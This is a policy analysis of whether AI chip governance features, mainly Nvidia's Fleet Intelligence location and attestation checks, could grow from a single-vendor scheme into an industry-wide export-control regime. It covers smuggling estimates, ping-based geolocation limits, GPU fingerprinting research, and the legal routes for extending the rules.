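# Starting AI chip governance with Nvidia: can rules for one vendor grow into an industry-wide regime?

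## What would starting with Nvidia alone involve?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Developers connect thousands of them in a data centre to train a single frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models. Nvidia is by far the largest vendor. It and AMD are the main companies that design graphics processing units (GPUs) and sell them to outside buyers. Google and Amazon design chips, such as Google's TPU, mainly for their own data centres. Huawei, which makes the Ascend line, is the leading designer in China. None of the four American companies manufactures its own chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

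Some researchers and legislators want to use these chips to control AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, a government can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and computing operations can be counted, unlike ideas and algorithms. A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) or its other software that helps an outside party check or limit how the chip is used. The Nvidia-first strategy is to apply such features to Nvidia's chips first, show that they work, and then write binding rules for every designer whose chips exceed a stated threshold.

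### Why governments want the features

The immediate reason is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, cannot reliably track a chip after delivery, so nobody knows how many reach China illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a statistical model that extrapolates from reported cases and assumes two routes: shell companies that re-export small lots from resellers, and front companies that pose as cloud providers and re-export part of much larger orders.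 At those volumes, smuggled chips would make up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year. This uncertainty is part of the case for the features, since a working location check would replace some of the guesswork with a count.

For some time, Nvidia disputed that its chips were being diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that their export terms do not allow. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan in 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his remark with press reports of vendors openly selling H100s, a controlled Nvidia chip, in Shenzhen. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe smugglers were moving computers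 with Nvidia chips inside.

A separate motive is the fear that frontier models might, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. Several authors have proposed international agreements that would cap or supervise large training runs. Countries would then need a way to check what is happening inside each other's data centres.

### The main kinds of feature

Location verification checks that a chip is in the country or site where its owner is allowed to keep it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares the available methods. According to the paper, someone can fake a GPS position with about $200 of equipment, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. Methods that rely on nearby phone masts or wifi routers also have a poor security record, and would typically require an extra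 antenna. IAPS preferred a method based on timing, in which a trusted landmark server at a known place exchanges a message with the chip. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The location estimate has an error of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but is often good enough to tell one country from another.

IAPS estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer cites, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. Both estimates are small compared with BIS's budget, which CNAS puts at $191 million.

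Attestation proves cryptographically which chip is replying and what firmware it runs, using a signature from a key held in the chip. Checking a chip's location by timing its replies depends on attestation, because without a signature another machine could answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary parts: keys fused into the GPU at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and a way to report the chip's identity and firmware to a remote party. The key is the weak point, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

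Usage metering would count the operations a chip performs, so that an inspector could tell whether its owner had done enough computing for a large training run. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia's engineers put them there for debugging. Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat, because firmware can access them. No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to carry one.

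Licences that unlock a chip go further, because they let an outside party restrict the hardware as well as observe it. RAND, a research organisation, described an "offline licensing" scheme in 2024 in which a GPU would fall back to 1 percent of its normal performance once its time-limited licence expired. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, through which Intel charges customers to unlock processor functions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would check for a current authorisation, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Ansari reports that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. RAND also described a "fixed set" feature, which would allow fast connections only among a pre-approved group of chips and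 so make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret.

Of these, only attestation and a form of location verification are in use today. Nvidia offers both through Fleet Intelligence, its software service for monitoring GPUs. Government-controlled licences and metering fit for regulation are still proposals. Nvidia largely accepts the mechanisms already in use and rejects those still proposed. In 2025 the company publicly argued against "kill switches" and hidden access in GPUs, and Transformer notes that timing-based verification needs neither. For the next few years, starting with Nvidia would therefore mean, in practice, starting with location and identity checks.

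### The four steps

No government has adopted the strategy as a plan, but it would involve four steps, and completing one would not guarantee the conditions needed for the next.

1. Trial. Nvidia turns a feature on for a defined group of chips, and someone outside the company examines the results. For this to lead anywhere, the trial has to include people who try to defeat the feature. A trial among willing customers would show only that honest owners can comply.

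2. Proof. The results show how often the feature notices a chip that has moved, how often it accuses an owner wrongly, and what it costs to run. BIS or another regulator has to see enough of the data to reach its own view, and has to find the error rates tolerable.

3. Template. The regulator turns the experience into a written requirement with a threshold and a test. Other designers must be able to meet it on their own hardware, which means that their chips need protected keys and signed firmware of comparable strength.

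4. Extension. The requirement binds every designer above the threshold. That takes legal authority over companies that never joined the trial, and political interest that has lasted until then.

One argument for starting with Nvidia is that it answers a complaint from industry. In July 2025, trade bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before it legislated on chip tracking. A trial on Nvidia's chips would provide much of the evidence on feasibility. Nvidia is also the natural choice for a trial because the smuggling cases reported in the press involve its chips, which already contain the necessary keys.

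The argument against starting with Nvidia alone is the time it would take. Ansari points out that hardware rules are workable only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, and thinks that period may last about as long as it would take to develop the more ambitious features. Going one company at a time may add only a modest delay for a software feature, but metering and licences need new silicon, so a designer that waited for Nvidia's results before starting work on them would add years.

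### Three legal forms

Nvidia could act voluntarily, and to some extent it does. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. A voluntary scheme can start quickly and needs no new law. But Nvidia decides which customers it covers and could later narrow it, and it doesn't bind AMD or Google. Huang (2026) says in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate committee, that he has come to recognise that no single company can stop smuggling, and he calls for industry and government to work together.

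Alternatively, the government could make the feature a condition of export licences. CNAS suggested such a condition in 2025, under which BIS would require chip owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. BIS could attach it to licences for Nvidia's products first. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extended licensing to exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whichever company designed them, with an exclusion for qualifying customers headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists four main changes, none of which is a duty to verify location, so BIS would have to add the condition. At least one firm seems open to it. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive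 at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, says his firm would adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped customers get approval.

In the remaining form, Congress passes a law covering all chip designers, similar to the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, and officials enforce it on Nvidia first. Rivals would know the requirement from the outset, and the regime would be less likely to stop at Nvidia because they would already have a duty to comply. But legislators would have to settle the requirement before they could learn from a trial what it should contain.

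### Two goals that need different coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant computing power that a regime can check. How much coverage the strategy needs depends on the government's goal.

Monitoring can catch smuggled chips even if it doesn't cover every chip. IAPS treats detecting smuggling as a narrower problem than general tracking, since the owner only has to show that a chip is not in a restricted country. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 2,000 monitored GPUs and 300 of them later stop responding. BIS then has a lead, even if it can't monitor the AMD chips in the next building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that honest owners could also use location reports as evidence that they have not diverted their chips, which might lighten their compliance work. Smugglers could switch to chips without the feature, but that would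 still be a setback if they want Nvidia's newest hardware.

Even for export control, knowing a chip's location solves only part of the problem, because a Chinese company can use a GPU over the internet while the chip stays at its licensed site. BIS (2026) gave this kind of remote access as the reason for its November rule.

Monitoring or limiting frontier training leaves much less room for gaps in coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This means tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing ones, and preventing misuse of supervised ones. Finding undeclared chips is hard even with every vendor in scope. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, which leaves 4.5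 million less clearly accounted for. Scher and Thiergart add that developers can increasingly spread one training run across several sites, so inspectors might have to watch facilities with as few as 5,000 chips.

A developer that trains on Google's TPUs would therefore escape an Nvidia-only regime, however well it worked. Governing training also requires different chip features from those used against smuggling, because a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing, and the tools that might show this are still immature. Export licences would help little, since they don't cover chips that stay in the United States. Success against smuggling would be evidence that location checks work, but only weak evidence that the same approach could govern training.

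### Who has proposed it

The early proposals were written for the whole industry. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) introduced the idea of "on-chip governance" and envisaged a security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips. Its recommendations, as summarised in IAPS's notice of the report, included a coordinating group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once someone has developed it. RAND's work on offline licensing and fixed sets followed in the same year. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) proposed easier export licensing as the incentive for firms to build the features. The CNAS smuggling report of June 2025 also addressed AI chip designers in general, and a month later the White House's AI Action Plan told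 the government to explore location verification on advanced chips.

IAPS came closest to a staged approach. It urged designers to experiment voluntarily on chips at particularly high risk of diversion, which in practice would have meant many of Nvidia's. But it selected chips by risk, not by company, and did not argue that rules should bind Nvidia before its competitors. Few authors, if any, explicitly defend starting with Nvidia. That order has come about more through events than through argument, as Nvidia was under the most pressure from Congress and moved first. The case for it therefore has to draw on arguments made for other purposes.

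Two objections apply whichever legal form the strategy takes. Officials may assume that an Nvidia-only regime covers all the computing that matters and stop looking for what it misses. If regulators then write the industry-wide rule around the feature Nvidia built, Nvidia's rivals will have to follow a design that their largest competitor controls.

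## What has Nvidia already agreed to do?

Nvidia has agreed to make Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, compulsory for neoclouds based outside the United States. The company first offered the software as an option and has now begun to require it of some buyers. In August 2025, Nvidia was still arguing publicly against building controls into its chips. Its technical position has changed less than the new requirement might suggest, because it still rejects any feature that would let an outsider switch off a GPU, and Fleet Intelligence cannot do so.

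### From refusal to a partial requirement

In the summer of 2025, Washington and Beijing were pushing Nvidia in opposite directions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* recounts that American legislators had proposed putting tracking devices on AI processors and disabling them remotely if an adversary used them illegally. The American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the regulator wanted to know whether Nvidia's products contained backdoors, hidden means of access that would let the United States bypass their security.

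That August, Nvidia publicly rejected the American idea, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit the same access. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) also quotes the company's view that no secret backdoor can be a good one. This argument is against hidden access and remote shutdown. It is much weaker against software that a customer knowingly installs, and Nvidia had built such software by the end of the year.

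In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and had demonstrated it privately. Customers could choose whether to install it. At the time, the Justice Department was prosecuting smuggling rings that had allegedly tried to send more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. According to The Standard, software experts thought Nvidia could add location verification without weakening its chips' security, so the August objection did not rule it out.

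In a post that month, Nvidia presented the same software differently, as an opt-in service that would help data centres avoid breakdowns and save power. It mentioned neither smuggling nor export controls, and repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The company appears to have first called the product GPU Health. In May 2026 Nvidia made it generally available, free of charge, as Fleet Intelligence, and still promoted it as a way to improve efficiency. Early customers who had tried it included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

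Nvidia first required registration with Fleet Intelligence in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, 6 November 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in the region now had to register to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider could presumably still buy Nvidia's chips without that status.

By then Nvidia was in political trouble. The US government was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, over suspected smuggling of GPUs to China. According to Martin, Nvidia's board reportedly forced Huang to resign in November amid questions about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, then reinstated him 11 days later.

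On 30 November, a week after his return, Nvidia announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. It also said it would continue "post-shipment verifications", in which it checks at customers' sites that products are still where they are permitted to be. A new chief compliance officer will report to Huang and the board. Bloomberg judged the overhaul to be a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

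Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee three days later. Its chairman, Tim Scott, opened by asking whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written statement, Huang said that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, a purpose that the company had not mentioned in its post a year earlier. He promised to share information with the government and cooperate with inquiries into Megaspeed. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, but the Megaspeed case shows why legislators want a firmer assurance than the company's belief. His statement did not extend the requirement to more customers or give a start date.

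### What the customer installs and what Nvidia receives

To use Fleet Intelligence, a customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent reports to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts. To enrol a server, an administrator downloads the agent, creates a token on Nvidia's website and runs a command that registers the machine. The server then appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes, according to the *Inventory* page of Nvidia's documentation for the tool.

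During enrolment the customer can also attach a "compute zone" label, which might name a data centre or a country. This label is only the customer's description of where the machine is. The service records a separate location for each server, and an auditor would need to distinguish the two.

The agent sends its data to Nvidia over an encrypted web connection. Much of the data describes the hardware's condition, such as how busy the GPUs are, how much power they draw, how hot they run and what errors they produce. Other data identify the machine. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* lists the serial number of each GPU, the server's public and private network addresses, its operating system, its driver and firmware versions, and its disks.

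Nvidia says that the agent collects only data about the machine and its state. Customers can check this by reading the agent's public source code or writing a sample of its output to a local file. An inspector with these records could tell whether a group of GPUs had been heavily used for a month, but not whether they had been training a frontier model or serving a chatbot.

The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says the customer can change the period. An adjustable period is reasonable for a maintenance tool but weak for an audit record, since a customer with something to hide could shorten it. A regulator relying on the tool would want to set a minimum.

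### How the tool checks identity

Attestation starts when the agent requests firmware and configuration measurements from a GPU. The GPU signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia, and the agent sends the signed evidence to a separate Nvidia service. That service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the customer requests it.

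The service also checks that each reply contains the right nonce, a number used only once, so that an owner cannot record a valid reply and replay it after the chip has gone. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the result of this test among the data held on each server, along with whether the chip's certificate has expired or been revoked by Nvidia. A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware produced the reply, but it doesn't show where that GPU was.

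### How the tool estimates location

For each server, the inventory report can show a city, a country, and a latitude and longitude. Nvidia's reference page for the report does not explain how the service determines them. The best public account is still in The Standard, where an Nvidia official said the software would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The official expected this to work about as well as other internet-based location services.

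This resembles the timing method that IAPS recommended, which works only if the chip itself signs the timed reply. Nvidia does not mention timing when it describes attestation, so it is unclear whether the two checks form a single exchange. If they are separate, a smuggler might be able to route a server's traffic through a relay computer in a permitted country. The genuine GPU would still pass its daily identity check, but the delay and network address would be the relay's. Testing would have to show how often the tool would be fooled or would wrongly flag an honest owner.

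Since version 1.5, customers have been able to download the inventory report with a digital signature from Nvidia, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The signature would let BIS confirm that the report came from Nvidia's service and had not been edited since, but not that the locations in it were correct.

The report also lists servers that a customer has deleted from the dashboard, with the date of removal, which is more useful against diversion. The service keeps a machine's original enrolment date even if the customer enrols it again, and it records when each machine last made contact. A neocloud that shipped 300 GPUs to China could not remove them from the report by deleting them from the dashboard, and an auditor could ask where they had gone. But someone would have to read the report and ask, and Nvidia has not said how often BIS will do so.

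### What Nvidia can do to the chip

Fleet Intelligence lets Nvidia observe a GPU but not control it. The agent is read-only, and in its December 2025 post Nvidia said the software cannot modify a GPU's configuration or underlying operations. It cannot slow the chip down, lock it or wipe it. This is consistent with what the company said in August 2025.

The customer has more control over the agent than Nvidia does. An administrator can uninstall it with two commands listed in Nvidia's *DEB Installation*. The GPUs would keep working, and Nvidia would see only that the server had stopped reporting. The same would happen if the agent lost its connection, so a lack of reports can mean theft, evasion or a badly configured firewall. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page tells customers to check their firewall rules when the agent cannot reach the service. Any penalty for not reporting would have to come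 from outside the chip, through Nvidia's sales contracts or BIS.

### Which chips it supports

Support varies by chip generation. The service can monitor five generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, but attests only the newest two.

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |
| Blackwell | GB300 | Yes | Yes |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
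| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |

Even on Blackwell and newer chips, the agent does not attest a GPU if the server is running in confidential-computing mode, which protects data while the chip processes it.

The most important gap is that Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation for Hopper chips, although the H100 has the basic hardware for it. For now, software on an H100 server can report a serial number to the tool, but no signature from the chip backs it up, so the tool cannot prove the identity of chips like the H100s on open sale in Shenzhen. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that Blackwell had more security features for attestation than its predecessors, and that the company was examining options for the older chips. The gap will shrink as customers replace Hopper chips, but old GPUs remain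 useful for years and are the most likely to turn up on a second-hand market.

### Who is bound and who is not

The requirement applies to "non-US" neoclouds. It does not cover American cloud companies, resellers that don't rent out GPUs themselves, or businesses, universities and governments that buy Nvidia servers for their own use. Nvidia did not define "non-US", so it is unclear whether the rule covers an American neocloud's data centre in Malaysia or a foreign neocloud's data centre in Texas.

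This scope covers only one of the two smuggling routes in CNAS's estimate. A front company that calls itself a neocloud would now have to install Fleet Intelligence and explain any servers that stopped reporting or appeared in the wrong country. A shell company that never claims to run a cloud would not have to do either, so some smugglers might present themselves as a different kind of customer.

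Nvidia's announcement gives no start date for the requirement and leaves open whether a neocloud must enrol the GPUs it already owns or only those it buys from now on. Whether existing GPUs are covered matters a good deal for diversion, because chips delivered before the rule could stay hidden indefinitely if they are exempt.

Nvidia has also not said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to install the tool. In Southeast Asia, a neocloud that refuses reportedly loses the chance to become an official partner. Elsewhere, Nvidia could refuse to sell it more chips, which would be a severe penalty for a company that rents them out, but Nvidia has not threatened to do so. The export-licensing system may provide a stronger incentive. If BIS began to favor applicants who use the tool, neoclouds would have a reason to install it regardless of Nvidia's own penalty.

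### How much of Nvidia's fleet it reaches

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about half of 1 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Nvidia has not published the total number of its own GPUs in use, but the tool must cover a higher share of those, since Epoch AI's count includes other designers' chips. Even if Nvidia designed only half of the 20.2 million, the share would be about 1 percent. The comparison is rough because the two counts may differ in which older models they include.

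In November, Fleet Intelligence was monitoring fewer GPUs for customers than the hundreds of thousands Nvidia runs in DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. It was also monitoring fewer than CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone.

The total could rise quickly once the requirement takes effect, because neoclouds buy in bulk. CRN Asia's *NVIDIA and Firmus partner on AI infrastructure for Batam data center* mentions a contract in Australia, held by the data-centre company Firmus, involving about 18,400 GB300 GPUs. Six contracts of that size would involve more GPUs than the tool covered at the end of November.

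Having the software on more GPUs would not necessarily provide better evidence. As far as one can tell, the first 100,000 GPUs mostly belong to customers who chose the software because it helps them run their data centres, and who have little reason to falsify what it reports. Nvidia has also not said how many of these GPUs are Blackwell or newer, the only ones the tool can attest, or how many are in countries where diversion is a serious risk. A regulator would learn more from those two figures than from the total.

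### Is this a pilot?

Nvidia's rollout of the tool is not yet a trial that could support a wider rule. The company has not stated what the tool must achieve to count as a success, such as noticing a relocated server within a certain number of days. Beyond the number of GPUs covered, it has released no results that bear on smuggling. Its May announcement included praise from the chief scientific officer of Lambda, a customer, but for the tool's alerts about failing hardware.

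Nvidia has not named an outside evaluator either. BIS will be able to use the tool's reports in its audits, which makes it more than a private maintenance system, but those audits examine the customer. An official who accepts a Fleet Intelligence report as evidence that a neocloud's GPUs are in Malaysia is assuming that the tool works. To test it, someone would have to move a server, disguise its traffic and see whether the report changed. Publishing the agent's code helps outside researchers look for flaws, but they cannot inspect the service Nvidia hosts in the same way.

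Nvidia has most of what it would need for a proper trial. The neoclouds form an identifiable group, and the service keeps a dated history for every server. If Nvidia's staff visited a sample of data centres and compared the serial numbers they found with the locations the software reported, the company could calculate an error rate within months. Nvidia has announced both the site visits and the software, but no plan to compare their results.

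Nvidia has expressed goodwill towards extending the approach to other vendors but has offered little detail. It supports legislation to give BIS's new remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, but it did not ask Congress for a similar law on location verification when it announced its own requirement. Huang called for a partnership between industry and government, but did not propose that AMD or Google adopt a comparable tool. BIS or Congress will probably have to take the initiative if Nvidia's programme is to become the first stage of an industry-wide regime. Nvidia may eventually have its own reasons to support them, since a requirement that burdens only its customers gives them a reason to consider a rival's chips.

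## What would a trial on Nvidia chips prove?

A good trial could measure how reliably timed messages confirm that an Nvidia GPU is in a permitted country, and how often they wrongly flag an honest owner. It would reveal much less about AMD's or Google's chips because, although the timing works the same way on any hardware, the proof of which chip is replying depends on keys and software that each designer builds separately. Engineers have already made the timing work on an H100, but it is still unclear how well it works when the owner wants to cheat.

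### What a reply time can rule out

Ping-based location verification locates a chip by timing its signed reply to a landmark server. The signal travels there and back, so the chip can be no farther from the server than the signal's speed multiplied by half the reply time.

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra, but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

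Radio signals travel faster through air than light does through glass, so the chip could be farther away than the fibre figure implies. A cautious regulator would instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no network can exceed. A reply within 5 milliseconds would then place the chip within 750 kilometres, which still rules out mainland China.

| Reply time | Greatest distance in fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
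|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Under the stricter limit, a server in Singapore could clear any chip that replied within 13 milliseconds. A round trip to Kuala Lumpur over direct fibre takes only about 3 milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time for slow equipment in a Malaysian data centre.

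An owner can easily add delay, by holding a reply back or sending it by a roundabout route, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Guangzhou look as if it were in Malaysia, the owner would have to remove delay, and the signal can't go faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, provided the reply comes from the right chip. A slow reply is weak evidence of where the chip is, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore might be in Guangzhou, or in nearby Johor behind a badly configured network.

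Verifying a chip's location is harder close to China. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so a server on Taiwan's coast would need a reply in under 0.9 milliseconds to rule out, by the stricter limit, that the chip is on the mainland. IAPS therefore recommends particularly dense networks of landmark servers around Taiwan and near the border between the two Koreas.

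Real networks are slower than these limits because cables bend and routers take time. In IAPS's later, more detailed protocol, the landmark servers first ping one another over known distances to calibrate how delays convert into distances. For each delay, the system sets a maximum distance that is greater than about 95 percent of the observed distances. This gives a tighter estimate than physics alone, but an owner with an unusually fast connection could be farther away than the estimated maximum. A regulator might use the calibrated distance to decide whom to investigate and keep the physical limit for firm conclusions.

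Each landmark would typically ping the chip 20 times and keep the fastest result, the one least affected by congestion. The system would then combine the estimates from several landmarks. It would repeat the process over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious pattern persisted.

### How accurate the checks have been

Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a start-up that programmed an H100 to exchange pings with Google data centres around the world. The response times located the chip to within 500 kilometres, which is precise enough to tell Singapore from China, but not Taiwan from Fujian. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also cites demonstrations on H100s as evidence that the method is feasible. These demonstrations show that Nvidia chips already on the market can be located this way without new silicon. But the people running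 the start-up's chip wanted the system to find it, so the trial doesn't show whether the method would work on an operator trying to hide a chip's location.

Other research has achieved better accuracy with more servers. IAPS cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that used 80 landmark servers to locate internet nodes in Europe with a median error under 100 kilometres. That result is encouraging, but a regulator would also need to know how large the biggest errors are, because half of the estimates are worse than the median and the worst ones produce false accusations.

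*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), published in September by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest public assessment of ways to locate chips. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They considered in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Feldgoise.

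Nvidia has not said whether the GPU itself signs Fleet Intelligence's timed reply, so a trial would have to establish this first. If the GPU does sign it, the service resembles the ping-based system that CSET favours. If not, it is closer to inventory software that also estimates location.

CSET's researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect, and at what cost. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, Tavenner reports. The detection rates behind this result come from a model, and a trial could replace them with measured rates. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends keeping inspections to follow up leads from pings.

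The same researchers think the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. One is its accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A ping therefore can't reliably tell nearby data centres apart. It also can't show who is using a chip remotely, even if the trial goes perfectly.

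### Checking that the right chip replied

The timing argument holds only as long as the signing key stays inside the monitored GPU. Nvidia's confidential-computing system supplies the attestation keys. A smuggler would have physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with such access.

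Tee and Happel propose identifying the GPU instead by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between any two GPUs. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. That order varies from one GPU to another, so it serves as a fingerprint.

The verifier also sends a seed, a number that changes which threads compete and how long each one waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so an owner can't record one fingerprint and replay it after moving the GPU. The manufacturer would collect fingerprints for many seeds before selling a GPU. Later, the verifier would pick one of those seeds that it hadn't used before and compare the GPU's fingerprint with the stored one.

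Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 H200s, a newer relative of the H100, rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and the other two as tests, then checked whether the closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match of two test runs, the match was correct every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

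These are good results for a first attempt, but the sample is small. A true error rate of 1.5 percent could still have produced the perfect score, and at that rate each round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would misidentify 1,500 of them. Picking the right GPU out of 24 is also easier than picking it out of millions. The test always matched a reply to the nearest registered GPU, but a regulator would also need to recognise a reply that came from none of them.

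Speed is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark server has to subtract from the total delay before it converts the rest into distance. An owner who could run the program 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 kilometres of fibre, which is more than the distance from Singapore to the Chinese mainland. Tee and Happel recognise the danger and mention overclocking, or running a chip above its rated speed, as one possible way to do this. They also say nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay stable when a GPU ages, moves or changes temperature.

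Fingerprints could still be useful in a slower identity check, separate from the pings, although an owner might then answer the two checks from different places. Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation for the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, so fingerprints might also help there. But someone trustworthy would have to record the fingerprints of GPUs that Nvidia has already sold, and some of those are now held by people who shouldn't have them.

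### The dispute over feasibility

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of advanced chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill's supporters say the technology already exists.

One of those supporters, the Illinois congressman Bill Foster, says that Nvidia agrees with him in private. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in an article of 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but that the company "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*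 (2026) and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) both summarise the interview.

His word is modest evidence by itself because he cosponsored the bill, but it fits what others have found. Independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and the company has since deployed a tool that estimates location. In October, when MIT Technology Review asked whether that tool could prevent smuggling, Nvidia declined to answer directly and called diversion "a drop in the bucket", according to Bot Mutiny. Less than two months later, Huang told the Senate that the tool was there to help detect and prevent diversion.

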